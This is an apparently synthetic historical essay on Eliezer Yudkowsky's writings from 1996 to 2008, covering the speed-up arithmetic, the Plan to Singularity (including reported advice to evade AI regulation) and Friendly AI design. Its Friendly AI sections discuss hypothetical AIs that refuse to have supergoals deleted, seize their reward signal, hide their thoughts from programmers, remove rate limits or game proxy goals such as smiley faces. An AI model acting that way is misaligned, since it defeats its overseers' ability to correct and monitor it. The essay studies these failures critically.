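# Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings from 1996 to 2008: from building superintelligence fast to making it safe first

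## 1996 to 2000: the case for building superintelligence as fast as possible

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He is best known for arguing that a machine much smarter than people would by default be fatal to them, and that nobody should build one before knowing how to give it the right goals. But in his earliest writings, from 1996 to 2000, he urged people to build superhuman AI as soon as they could, and he saw delay as the main danger.

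Yudkowsky started from an idea of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that technology would soon create minds with greater-than-human intelligence, and that these would create still smarter ones on ever shorter time scales. Beyond that point, which he called the Singularity, human models of the future would stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Part of the reasoning came from the statistician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual task will also design better machines. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and thought that nobody could keep a mind locked up if it ran a million times faster than the people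 confining it.

Yudkowsky came across the idea of the Singularity in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that his first thought was "Yes, he's right" and his second was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He posted that recollection to the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who wanted technology to remove the usual limits on lifespan and intelligence. He also posted many of his early announcements and arguments there. He used "Singularity" more narrowly than Vinge did, to mean the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

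The early texts also use some technical terms. A *seed AI* starts out below human level but can redesign itself, and then use the ability it has gained to redesign itself again. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the numbers for its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. On this account, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

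### The speed-up sum

Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay "Staring into the Singularity" on 18 November, when he was seventeen, in *Sites*, a message to the Extropians list. He gave the essay's practical lesson as an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

The essay's best-known passage is a piece of arithmetic. Yudkowsky kept revising the essay, and the last version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), dates from 27 May of that year. This section follows the version online in October 2005, when Papworth (2005) quoted the passage in a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, so some details may be later than 1996.

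Suppose computing speed doubles every two years. Researchers bring that doubling about, so one can restate it: speed doubles for every two years of research. Now let the researchers be AIs of human ability, running on the computers they are improving. The first doubling takes them two years. After that they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year by the calendar, the next six months, and so on:

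2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, *n* doublings take 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years. Ten doublings, a thousandfold speed-up, take 3.996 years, and infinitely many take four. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had made much the same argument in 1985. Yudkowsky calculated that computers would match the raw processing power of the brain in 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner.

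The result depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same two years of thinking. If each doubling instead takes *r* times as much research as the one before, the series sums to 4/(2 − *r*) years for *r* below 2. That gives the original four years when *r* = 1 and eight years when *r* = 1.5. When *r* = 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so the AIs manage only one doubling every two years, which is the human pace, and the Singularity never comes. The sum also leaves out everything that does not speed up with thought. If each new generation of chips spends three months in a factory, no interval can fall below three months. Speed would still grow extremely fast, by a factor approaching sixteen a year, but it would never become infinite.

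The trend doesn't determine the value of *r*, because it came from human researchers whose brains stayed the same speed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue, meaning roughly how much more ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself. He had taken this quantity for granted in his 1996 calculation.

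He had begun to worry about it much earlier. Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would jump immediately from there to something drastically superhuman. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised and answered it with a model of three quantities: the AI's hardware, the efficiency of its code, and its intelligence. A smarter AI writes more efficient code, which makes it smarter again. This process stalls if each gain brings a much smaller one, and takes off if each gain brings one at least as large.

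Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to stall well below the human level, at the stage where a program can polish its parts without understanding its overall design. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could revise some of its own rules, had run into this kind of limit. He thought an AI that got past it would combine human-style reasoning with a direct perception of code, and would be a far better programmer than its creators.

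Yudkowsky himself also gave the best argument for More's view. Nearly all humans have about the same intelligence, which could be a sign of a universal bottleneck. He replied that human brains do not rewrite their own wiring, so the level they reached shows little about a system that does. This blocks the inference from humans to AIs, but it gives no evidence that an AI's intelligence would rise steeply, and he didn't claim that it did. He called his conclusions guesses, said repeatedly that More could be right, and allowed that an AI might stay at human level for as long as ten years.

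### "If anything is right, this is"

None of this shows that anyone should want superintelligence built. On that question, Yudkowsky at first relied on intuition. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled being asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. It had seemed obvious to him that intelligence had a great deal to do with ethics, and so that superintelligence would imply "supermorality". His example was the difficulty of explaining the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee.

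He then looked for an argument that nobody could escape. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs it and dates it to 1997. He reasoned that nobody knows whether life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome has a utility of zero, so that possibility favours no action over any other, and one can ignore it and act as if life does have a meaning. People have failed for 2,500 years to work out what the meaning is, so the problem is probably too hard for them, and they should build a mind that can solve it. If someone objected that this mind might wipe out humanity, his answer was that they were claiming either that wiping out humanity is the right thing to do, or that there is no right thing to do, in which case building the machine isn't wrong either.

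Yudkowsky reconstructed this argument from memory, as a critic, after he had stopped believing it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) admitted that he was no longer sure of the order or years of these events. But the central step appears in his writing from the period. In *Singularity Analysis*, he gave "moderate probability" to life being meaningless and wrote that he did not worry about it because it "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations". In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) referred readers to his online Meaning of Life FAQ for the theory of choice behind such calculations.

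An example with invented numbers shows why the cancellation seemed to work and where it fails. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life has an objective meaning, in which case building the superintelligence is worth 100 and refraining is worth 40. The rows below differ only in what happens in the other 90% of cases.

| If life has no objective meaning | Expected utility of building | Expected utility of refraining |
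|---|---|---|
| every outcome is worth 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| every outcome is worth 100 | 10 + 90 = 100 | 4 + 90 = 94 |
| people's preferences still count: building kills everyone (0), refraining does not (50) | 10 + 0 = 10 | 4 + 45 = 49 |

In the first row, building wins by 6, and it would still win with any nonzero chance of an objective meaning. The second row gives the same margin. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008, the outcomes without an objective meaning cancel because they are equal, whether or not they are zero. In the third row, people still prefer to live even without an objective meaning, so the outcomes are no longer equal, nothing cancels, and refraining wins by a wide margin. With these figures, building comes out ahead only if the chance of an objective meaning is above about 45%, so the decision now depends on the probability that the argument was supposed to make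 irrelevant.

Yudkowsky later concluded that he had mistakenly thought of utility as a kind of substance that outcomes contain, and of "should" as a force that would bind any mind able to work out what it should do. The reply about extinction depends on the second idea, because it assumes that whatever a superintelligence concludes it should do is what humans mean by "right". Without that assumption, a machine could destroy humanity and be wrong to do so, or not care about right and wrong at all. He also blamed his haste. Because so much was at stake, he had thought it acceptable to act on his best guess without first rigorously defining "intelligence" or "meaning".

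In a 1998 post on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky was still sure that the "Powers" (superintelligences) would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He still wanted to build superintelligence. He wrote that his dedication was "fairly unaffected" as the probabilities of the various outcomes ranged between 0% and 90%, and he asked, "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater"? He had therefore seen the possibility of extinction years before he changed his mind about what to do, but he did not yet have a way to count it as a reason against going ahead.

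### The Plan to Singularity

In 1998 Yudkowsky also published "Coding a Transhuman AI", a long design sketch for a seed AI that he named Elisson. He thought a mind would need a great deal of separate design work, not just a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. Much of that work would go into modules for particular domains. Each module would be able to represent the objects in its domain, notice simple facts about them, understand how they serve a purpose, and invent new ones. The crucial module would deal with computer code. Humans have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter.

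How to get from there to a working machine was the subject of the *Plan*. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced it on the Extropians list on New Year's Day, with 2010 as the target date, "assuming we get started soon". (Details here follow version 1.0.10, last modified in April 2001.)

Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to come before military nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to a war that could kill everyone, because it lacked the built-in limits that had made nuclear war unlikely. A superintelligence could prevent this war if it came first. He estimated when each major technology would arrive at the current pace if none of the others came first. He thought nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, had at least an even chance of arriving by 2010. He put AI at 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers at 2040. AI was the one rival technology that money and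 programmers might bring forward by ten years, so he set 2010 as the deadline and called 2005 preferable.

He thought a small private team could not move that fast but an industry could. The *Plan* therefore begins with tools that businesses would want for their own reasons. Flare was to be a new programming language in which programs, data and the state of a running program would all be written in XML, a text format with labelled parts, so that people and AIs could attach notes to any piece of a program. Aicore, an open-source AI framework, would first be useful to businesses for finding bugs and cutting the cost of software. Volunteers and companies would extend both. In time Aicore would understand programs well enough to rewrite its own code, and researchers would turn the best version into Elisson.

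They would then "quietly" rent a supercomputer for the final run. If the run worked, the new mind would use a small laboratory to invent full nanotechnology, probably within days, and send out tiny machines to disable nuclear weapons before revealing itself. Yudkowsky wrote that the loss of 150,000 lives a day would then stop.

Much of this existed only as notes. Flare had half a megabyte of them but no finished design. Yudkowsky described the first version of Aicore as "simply an idea" and the development times as "wild guesses". He thought roughly $100,000 would be enough to get started.

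The *Plan* treats governments mainly as an obstacle. Yudkowsky wanted supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI development, "or evade those regulations if they are successful". He suggested keeping copies of all materials in several offshore locations and being prepared to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. He thought it might also have to go underground, with anonymous contributors sending in encrypted code. He had already dropped an earlier scheme to run the final program across the Internet, largely because it would have been a tempting target for regulation or protest.

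### How far the Plan treats AI as a danger

Yudkowsky did consider the danger of AI, and he asked for safeguards at two stages. Once many copies of Aicore were sharing their improvements across the world, he wanted people to "at least start thinking about" a runaway, so he required a simple interim goal system. The third version of Aicore was to have a "safe" goal system with almost all the precautions one would want in a real AI. He also thought that AI in every program and device could be "nearly as bad as nanotechnology". He declined to explain how, and the harm he went on to discuss was economic upheaval.

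The strategy gives these precautions little weight. The *Plan* defines failure as any event that sterilizes the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System. An AI that replaced humanity would be intelligent life, so on the strict wording its victory would not be a failure, although Yudkowsky said that most supporters wanted to share the Singularity with as many people as possible. In the description of the final run, the tiny machines are assigned to keep the "newborn Mind safe from humanity" and to keep humanity from harming itself, but not to protect humanity from the mind.

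Yudkowsky came closest to the real question in an appendix, where he asked whether it would make sense to hold AI back if minds that began as humans turned out nicer than minds that began as AIs. He answered no, because infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanotechnological war more likely. That is reasonable given his estimates, since even a risky AI may be the better bet if waiting would probably lead to war. But the comparison also requires a figure for how likely the AI is to be lethal, which the appendix does not give. He doubted that a mind's origin made any difference, and wrote that he did not think humanity could "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". He later judged that rushing to build AI in this way would have killed everyone.

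### Singularitarians and their Institute

A plan this large needed recruits, and Yudkowsky thought about how to find them without causing alarm. His Future Shock Levels rank people by the most advanced technology they can contemplate without distress, from level 0, the everyday present, to level 4, the Singularity. The Foresight Institute, in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky applied the scale to publicity, advising writers not to take an audience up more than two levels at a time.

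*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), written for people who were already convinced, redefined the word "Singularitarian". It had meant someone who advocated the idea that a Singularity was coming, and it now meant someone who thought the creation of greater-than-human intelligence was desirable *and worked to bring it about*. Another requirement, "Globalism", ruled out anyone who wanted a private Singularity. Members could believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity, so long as they believed it would exterminate them too.

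The *Plan* had proposed a nonprofit to fund this work, run by someone else because Yudkowsky was "extremely reluctant" to act as founder. The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, so the sections on how to set up an institute were no longer needed. Yudkowsky soon added a note to the *Plan* saying that much of it was out of date. He no longer thought that an AI industry was necessarily needed, and the Institute had no current plans to develop its AI as open source. A private research team would instead build the seed AI in three stages, because a better understanding of the problem seemed to have made it cheaper to solve. The older strategy remained as a fallback.

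The note kept the aim of winning the race against nanotechnology with a seed AI, but changed who would decide what the AI was like. Thousands of programmers and companies were originally going to shape the system over a decade, whereas now a handful of people would choose its goals. By April 2001, when Yudkowsky revised the *Principles*, he was calling that part of the work Friendly AI.

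## 2000 to 2002: Friendly AI as a safeguard, and its first critics

In 2000 Yudkowsky still thought he had proved that if anything was right to do, building a superintelligence was, so nobody could have a good reason to oppose it. Then, as Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he wondered whether some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life has no meaning.

His first answer was that if life has no meaning then nothing is right, including respecting those people's wishes. But they would already have a reason to fight his project and back one that promised to spare them, and the fight could do damage even if life did have meaning. He thought especially of Brian Atkins, whose money had started the Singularity Institute and who would presumably rather live. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps out of altruism should not come to regret it. He also refused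 to keep quiet about the problem, partly because he expected Atkins to find out.

So Yudkowsky began to work out a "fallback" morality that programmers could write into the AI, in case superintelligences did not derive their own goals from pure logic. He thought this was a minor fix, but it meant he had to ask how anyone would put a morality into code, a question he had until then left to the superintelligence.

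His strategy hardly changed. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he described his 2001 idea of Friendly AI as a contingency plan added to the old plan. He had dropped the open-source project but still meant to start coding as soon as the Institute had enough money. By 2008 he thought he should have stopped and rethought everything, because the old plan had assumed that AI could not be dangerous. Having a fallback let him raise his estimate of the chance that he had been wrong in small steps, such as from 10% to 20%, without facing one large mistake.

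He also wrote in 2008 that his 2001 self had not yet admitted to being wrong in any important way. That seems a little harsh, since in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, from June 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) said that he had spent "at least one or two years" relying entirely on the possibility of an objective morality, and explained what had forced him to abandon that position. He now treated objective morality as one possibility among others. Though much of his philosophy had changed by then, he had kept most of his earlier schedule for building superintelligence.

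### A mind without human motives

In the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it has improved itself far beyond the human level. He designed for a hard case, in which an AI becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, it can rewrite its own goals, and its makers get no second chance. In that case, a safeguard that relied on the AI staying weak or believing something false would eventually fail, so being Friendly had to be one of the AI's own goals.

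He thought this was feasible because an AI would not have human motives unless someone put them there. A man who is punched in the nose gets angry and wants to punch back, but a young AI might only conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. Retaliation is a complicated instinct that evolved because it discouraged further attacks, and such instincts do not appear in source code by accident. Yudkowsky said the same of selfishness. Evolution added it to human minds, so an AI's designer would not have to remove or suppress it.

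People often answered that retaliation is useful, so a clever AI would adopt it anyway. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI might retaliate when this served its goals, but argued that it would have no reason to make retaliation a goal in itself. Doing so might save 1% of its reaction time, or far less, and would make it retaliate even when this harmed all its other goals.

This is a good argument against expecting an AI to rebel out of resentment, but a much weaker one against expecting it to harm people in pursuit of something else. Whether it would do that depends on its goals. Yudkowsky himself gave the example of an AI whose only goal is to keep traffic moving, which might run over pedestrians simply because it has never occurred to it that this is bad.

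### Telling an AI that its goal was a mistake

In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the only *supergoal*, the only thing the AI values for itself. Everything else is a *subgoal*, which has value only so far as the AI predicts that it will lead to Friendliness. For instance, programmers may want a young AI to spend most of its time improving itself. They should explain to it that a more capable Friendly AI will do more good later, rather than make self-improvement a second supergoal. Self-improvement then loses its value wherever it stops serving Friendliness.

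The supergoal itself could still contain a mistake. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, who protests that this is not what "love" meant.

If the AI takes its goal as correct by definition, it will ignore the protest, because an AI with a different goal would make fewer copies. The same reasoning applies to any fixed goals. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and a programmer wants to delete one. If the AI agrees, its future self will pursue only the other two, so refusing is better by the goals it has now.

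An obvious fix is to make the AI's real goal that the programmer be satisfied with its goals. The AI then drops the plan to make copies, but offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

Yudkowsky's solution was *external reference semantics*. The AI treats "Friendliness" as the name of something outside its mind, and its current description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about that thing. The programmers' statements are evidence for or against the hypothesis, much as a telescope reading is evidence about a star.

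He worked through the probabilities for a general case, which fits this one. The AI starts out 90% sure that an action is Friendly. It expects its programmers to object to 90% of unFriendly actions and to only one Friendly action in 10,000. In 100,000 such cases, they would object to 9,000 unFriendly actions and 9 Friendly ones. An objection therefore raises the probability that the action is unFriendly from 10% to 99.9%, and the AI gives up its plan.

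The AI also has a reason to welcome correction before it happens. If, for example, it has a 90% chance of settling on the right goal by asking the programmers and a 50% chance by guessing, it would judge cutting off communication to be a bad move.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the programmers almost never object wrongly. If the AI thought that they objected to one Friendly action in ten, it would expect 9,000 mistaken objections alongside the 9,000 correct ones, so after an objection it would put the chance that its action was Friendly at 50%. A young AI believes that the programmers are reliable because they typed that belief in. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular but argued that it did no harm as long as the programmers really were reliable.

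He pointed out other ways for the correction to fail. An AI could have numbers labelled "probabilities" that were actually adjustable strengths for its goals. Its true goal would then be whatever signal adjusted them, and it would have a motive to seize control of that signal. The correction could also come too late. In one version of the story, the AI willingly accepts the correction but has already converted the Midwest. In the last version, it remembers having been wrong before, decides that a ten-second delay would do little harm, and asks before acting.

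A deeper difficulty appears once the AI is much smarter than its programmers. At some point, which Yudkowsky called the Bayesian Boundary, it can predict everything they might say, so it learns nothing new from an actual objection. He wanted the AI to act on what they would have said for valid reasons, which requires a way to tell which reasons are valid.

### Errors in the programmers themselves

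He proposed *causal validity semantics* for this. The AI would treat its code and goals as the result of a chain of causes running from the programmers' intentions through their keystrokes to the finished program. Anything that made the result differ from what the programmers intended would be an error, which the AI should undo. Yudkowsky compared this to typing "frqendly" instead of "friendly" and deleting the "q" because you never meant to type it. The AI would likewise trace its plan for copying people back to a badly chosen word and consider what the programmer had been trying to achieve.

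The programmer's intention may itself be wrong, for example because the programmer is prejudiced or has misunderstood ethics. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn the considerations behind people's moral judgements as well as the judgements themselves, so that it could recognise mistakes its makers had missed. It should even be able to conclude that causal validity semantics was a bad idea and replace it. In the end, its values would rest on what almost all humans share. He imagined combining everyone's motives. Selfishness would roughly cancel out, because each person's selfishness favours a different person, while impartial altruism would add up.

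The source of this process's authority is unclear. Yudkowsky's guiding rule was that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause, but tracing the causes back leads to evolution and then chemistry, where nothing is valid or invalid. He admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part". In practice, something already in the AI also has to decide which human motives count as mistakes, and if that part is wrong, the AI will correct itself towards the wrong target and judge that it has succeeded.

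### Five levels of mind

All of this requires an AI that can understand what people mean. Yudkowsky described how to build one in "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (2001) and "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which he wrote in 2002 but which did not appear in print until 2007. By then he had abandoned the design.

He divided a mind into five levels, each built on the one below:

- *Code* is what the programmers write.
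- *Sensory modalities* are systems for handling a particular kind of information, as the visual cortex does in humans.
- *Concepts* are patterns that the mind abstracts from its experience in those modalities.
- *Thoughts* are structures that combine concepts.
- *Deliberation* is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts or plans something.

A mind needs some experience of shapes and weights before it can have the concept of a full cup. It can then think that this cup is full, and work out how to carry it across a room without spilling it.

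On this view, programmers can write the modalities directly, but most of what they care about is at higher levels. They can give the AI a rough version of a concept, which it must then fill in from experience, so typing the word "Friendliness" into a program would achieve almost nothing. Programmers can't simply write in the response to correction either, because an AI must be able to think about its programmers' beliefs before it can treat their objections as evidence.

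### Safeguards during self-improvement

Yudkowsky noted that the point of takeoff would depend on computing power and the AI's skill with code, not on how much it had learned about ethics. An AI might therefore learn to rewrite itself before it understood Friendliness. He thought Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk by switching on Eurisko, because nothing in the program would have guided it if it had taken off.

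One safeguard was a *controlled ascent*. The system would count its own improvements and slow down if the number shot up, giving the programmers time to catch up. This is easy to arrange in a primitive AI, but an AI that can edit its own code could remove the counter, so it would have to agree to the pause. Yudkowsky thought that a Friendly AI would accept a temporary delay but probably not a permanent one. He also wanted any pause to be short so that a less careful project could not get ahead, a prospect that made him "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous".

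Yudkowsky hoped that the AI would help design its own safeguards. It could reason that if a later version of itself wanted to hide its thoughts from the programmers, that version had more likely gone wrong than found a good reason for secrecy. It should therefore help build a safeguard that the later version could not defeat. One option that would take little effort to build was a program that writes readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to storage that nobody can alter. This would work only if the summaries revealed a wish to hide something, in a form people could recognise, before the AI acted on it. An AI that had already gone wrong would also have no reason to cooperate, and Yudkowsky wrote that once an AI stops wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost".

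None of this made him want to slow down. He expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. Faster computers would make AI easier to build without understanding it, but would not make Friendliness any easier. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after computers became powerful enough for AI. This argument depends on his estimate, because if Friendliness takes much longer than the rest, a careful project will finish after less careful ones.

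### Hibbard, Goertzel and the question of control

Much of the early criticism came on SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list, which he named after the highest of his Future Shock Levels. The most persistent critic was Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In May 2003 he complained in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) that the Institute ignored politics. He argued that corporations would build AIs for profit and governments would build them for power, whatever the researchers wanted, and that only a public movement and democratic regulation could force them to serve everyone.

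He also found the theory vague. The guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously. The full definition of Friendliness required an AI that already understood most of humanity, so it gave no guidance for the AI's education before then.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day and conceded a good part of the second complaint, calling *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete". He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI's senses, and computations the AI knew how to perform. He did not yield on politics, arguing that the main danger was that someone would destroy the world by accident. Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could, he argued, give it values that represented humanity, and people without that knowledge were "simply fighting over who gets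 to commit suicide".

Hibbard (2003) answered that an AI built for military victory might kill a great many people while doing what its owners intended. Yudkowsky then challenged him to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard replied that he based his case on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation. He later drafted a rule at the Institute's request.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years, thought the two men were really disagreeing about speed. In a message that Hibbard quoted, he separated people who thought a "hard takeoff" reasonably likely, with one system suddenly improving itself after a radical insight, from those who expected a "soft takeoff". This difference explains a lot of the quarrel. If one AI shoots ahead of everything else, its builders' competence matters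 most and a regulator may have no time to act. Who owns powerful AI and what they want matter much more if many organisations acquire it gradually.

Goertzel's disagreement with the Institute later sharpened. In a 2010 essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", he rejected the claim that advanced AI would very probably end the human race unless someone first had a provably safe design. He said the Institute had never properly argued for this, and he expected people to learn much of what they needed to know by experimenting with early systems.

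### The smiling faces

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed first building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. He warned against simply maximising average happiness, which might reward a machine for letting unhappy people die.

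In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy an AI that valued happy expressions. The AI would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard responded that the essence of intelligence is a simulation model of the world. He had argued earlier that an AI would use such a model to develop its simple starting values into a concern for people's long-term happiness. But a better model only helps an AI foresee the results of its actions, so an AI that values happy expressions would foresee the mannequins and approve of them.

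In a draft of his chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiling faces. He asked whether an AI that had learned to recognise smiles would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He compared this AI to an army neural network that was supposed to detect tanks but had learned to detect cloudy days instead, though he acknowledged that the story might be apocryphal.

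Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one kind of neural network. In a reply that Yudkowsky quoted in *Magical Categories* (2008), Hibbard also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a system that recognized human expressions too well to be fooled by a molecular smiley face.

Yudkowsky answered that a neural network the size of a planet would make the same mistake if it learned from the same examples. His was the stronger argument. A superintelligence could easily tell a person from a smiley face and still prefer the smiley face, because photographs of smiling people fit the rule "reward happy humans" and the rule "reward this arrangement of shapes" equally well, and greater intelligence does not reveal which rule the programmers had in mind.

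By then Hibbard had changed his proposal. In June 2006 he wrote that the AI should keep learning to recognise humans and their emotions, since people might one day want to take other physical forms. In a 2004 paper he had also suggested using people's agreement to train the AI's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could then manufacture tiny speakers that chirped their approval. To avoid this, an AI has to treat approval as evidence of something else. External reference semantics had been an attempt at this, but Yudkowsky still could not define what approval was evidence of in terms a programmer could use.

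## 2002 to 2006: the halt, the proposal for what an AI should want, and the turn to risk

In 2002 Yudkowsky gave up his plan to start coding an AI because he had decided he did not understand the problem well enough. He described this change in a series of blog posts in September and October 2008, known as his "Coming of Age" posts.

### A process that steers the future

While working on "Levels of Organization", Yudkowsky had been contrasting natural selection, which works by blind trial and error, with human intelligence, which plans ahead. He recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he then began a science-fiction story about a physical effect, similar to the Outcome Pump in his later posts, that made a chosen outcome happen without evolving or thinking. With three examples, he saw that each was an *optimization process*, a process that steers the future into a small region of what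 is possible.

This sounds close to the familiar idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. But people who talk about an AI's goals easily go on to say that it will notice its goals are not what its programmers meant, or will be wise enough to pick better ones, which nobody would expect of a physical effect that makes certain outcomes happen. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a model that links actions to outcomes, joined to a utility function that ranks the outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer the world somewhere else. In 2001 he had not known whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips, but now he thought it clearly could.

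Yudkowsky looked back at the AI he had designed in 1997, when he expected a superintelligence to discover the meaning of life. He concluded that the design, so far as it made sense at all, would have wiped out humanity and turned everything into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run. He did not spell out why, but presumably an AI still searching for its final goal would gather whatever helps with almost any goal, and this one would never have found its final goal.

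Roko, a commenter on the post, objected that not every mind maximises a utility function, and said he had seen no evidence that minds become maximisers as they rewrite themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not maximisers. The objection matters for predicting what kind of AI people will build, but the 1997 argument still fails if even one possible kind of superintelligence would pointlessly kill everyone.

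### The new rule

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dated this realisation to late 2002. For years he had argued that pressing ahead was the best choice available, even allowing for the risk of a fundamental mistake. He now saw that a good argument for taking a risk does not make the risk smaller. Even the most careful project could kill everyone, because being more careful than the others does not guarantee being careful enough. He also noticed that people who do not know the rules of a subject cannot estimate how much harm their ignorance will do. When he told other would-be AI builders how small a target they had to hit, they asked how he could be sure they would miss. He compared this to asking how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery.

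Yudkowsky decided that only one policy could have saved him while he was still ignorant: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He stopped planning to write code, although he knew he would lose standing in a field that respected people who had code or were about to write some.

He took his idea of what it means to know something from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) describes how Jaynes, in his book on probability theory, reached the same answer by several routes and found the step at which people with a different answer had gone wrong. Yudkowsky wanted to understand his own subject that well before he built anything. He now had to see why a design was the only correct way to do the job, not just fail to see why it wouldn't work. None of his old theories came close to this standard, so he discarded them and took up probability and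 decision theory, hoping to extend them to minds that reason about and rewrite themselves.

### Legg's objection

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, thought this strategy was risky. In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building a powerful AI, so someone else would build one first.

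Yudkowsky answered that working on Friendliness meant working on AI itself, with most of the possible designs ruled out as unstable, and that it could not be added or left out as a separate part. He had already found some basic problems that looked lethal, and other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding them. A shortage of time would not make the problem any easier, and he thought people could see what it required only if they stopped thinking about their rivals.

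Legg replied that a small group working on a harder version of the problem with fewer methods would probably lose the race, and its work would then make no difference. He would rather someone build a machine that would "only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would.

Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement between Legg and Yudkowsky. Suppose a careful project has a 5% chance of finishing first, its AI would be 95% likely to be safe, and any rival's AI would be lethal. Humanity then has a 4.75% chance of survival. If hurrying raised the project's chance of finishing first to 40%, humanity's chances would improve as long as the hurried AI was more than about 12% likely to be safe. Legg thought it might not be very hard to improve on researchers who ignored safety. Yudkowsky thought a design nobody properly understood had almost no chance of being safe. If he was right,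 hurrying would gain nothing, but his rule would still not stop anyone else. He also could no longer assume, as he had in 2001, that Friendliness would be a small part of the work.

### How reliable the 2008 account is

Yudkowsky was unsure of the order and years of these events, and could not say whether he had read Jaynes before or after he saw his mistake. The dates he gave do not quite agree. In two of the posts he wrote of six lost years, which gives 2002 counting from his first essay and 2003 counting from the 1997 design. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* thought most of this had happened about a year earlier, and remembered being intensely relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. That memory fits Yudkowsky's decision to take Friendliness seriously better than his decision to stop.

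*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is a better check because it dates from the time. Yudkowsky already wrote there of a "Really Powerful Optimization Process" and said he would not trust any design until he saw that it worked, so he had both the idea and the rule by May 2004. But he told the story differently then. He wrote that he had made a huge philosophical blunder at sixteen and admitted the problem at twenty, which would be 1999 or 2000. He was also fairly proud of the Friendliness work that followed, whereas in 2008 he called it a rearguard action against the truth.

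He also stopped less completely than the later posts suggest. He had put off writing code but still intended to build an AI. On a page written around 2005 for would-be programmers, he described the theory of AI "we're planning to use" and hoped that a few brilliant people could carry the project out.

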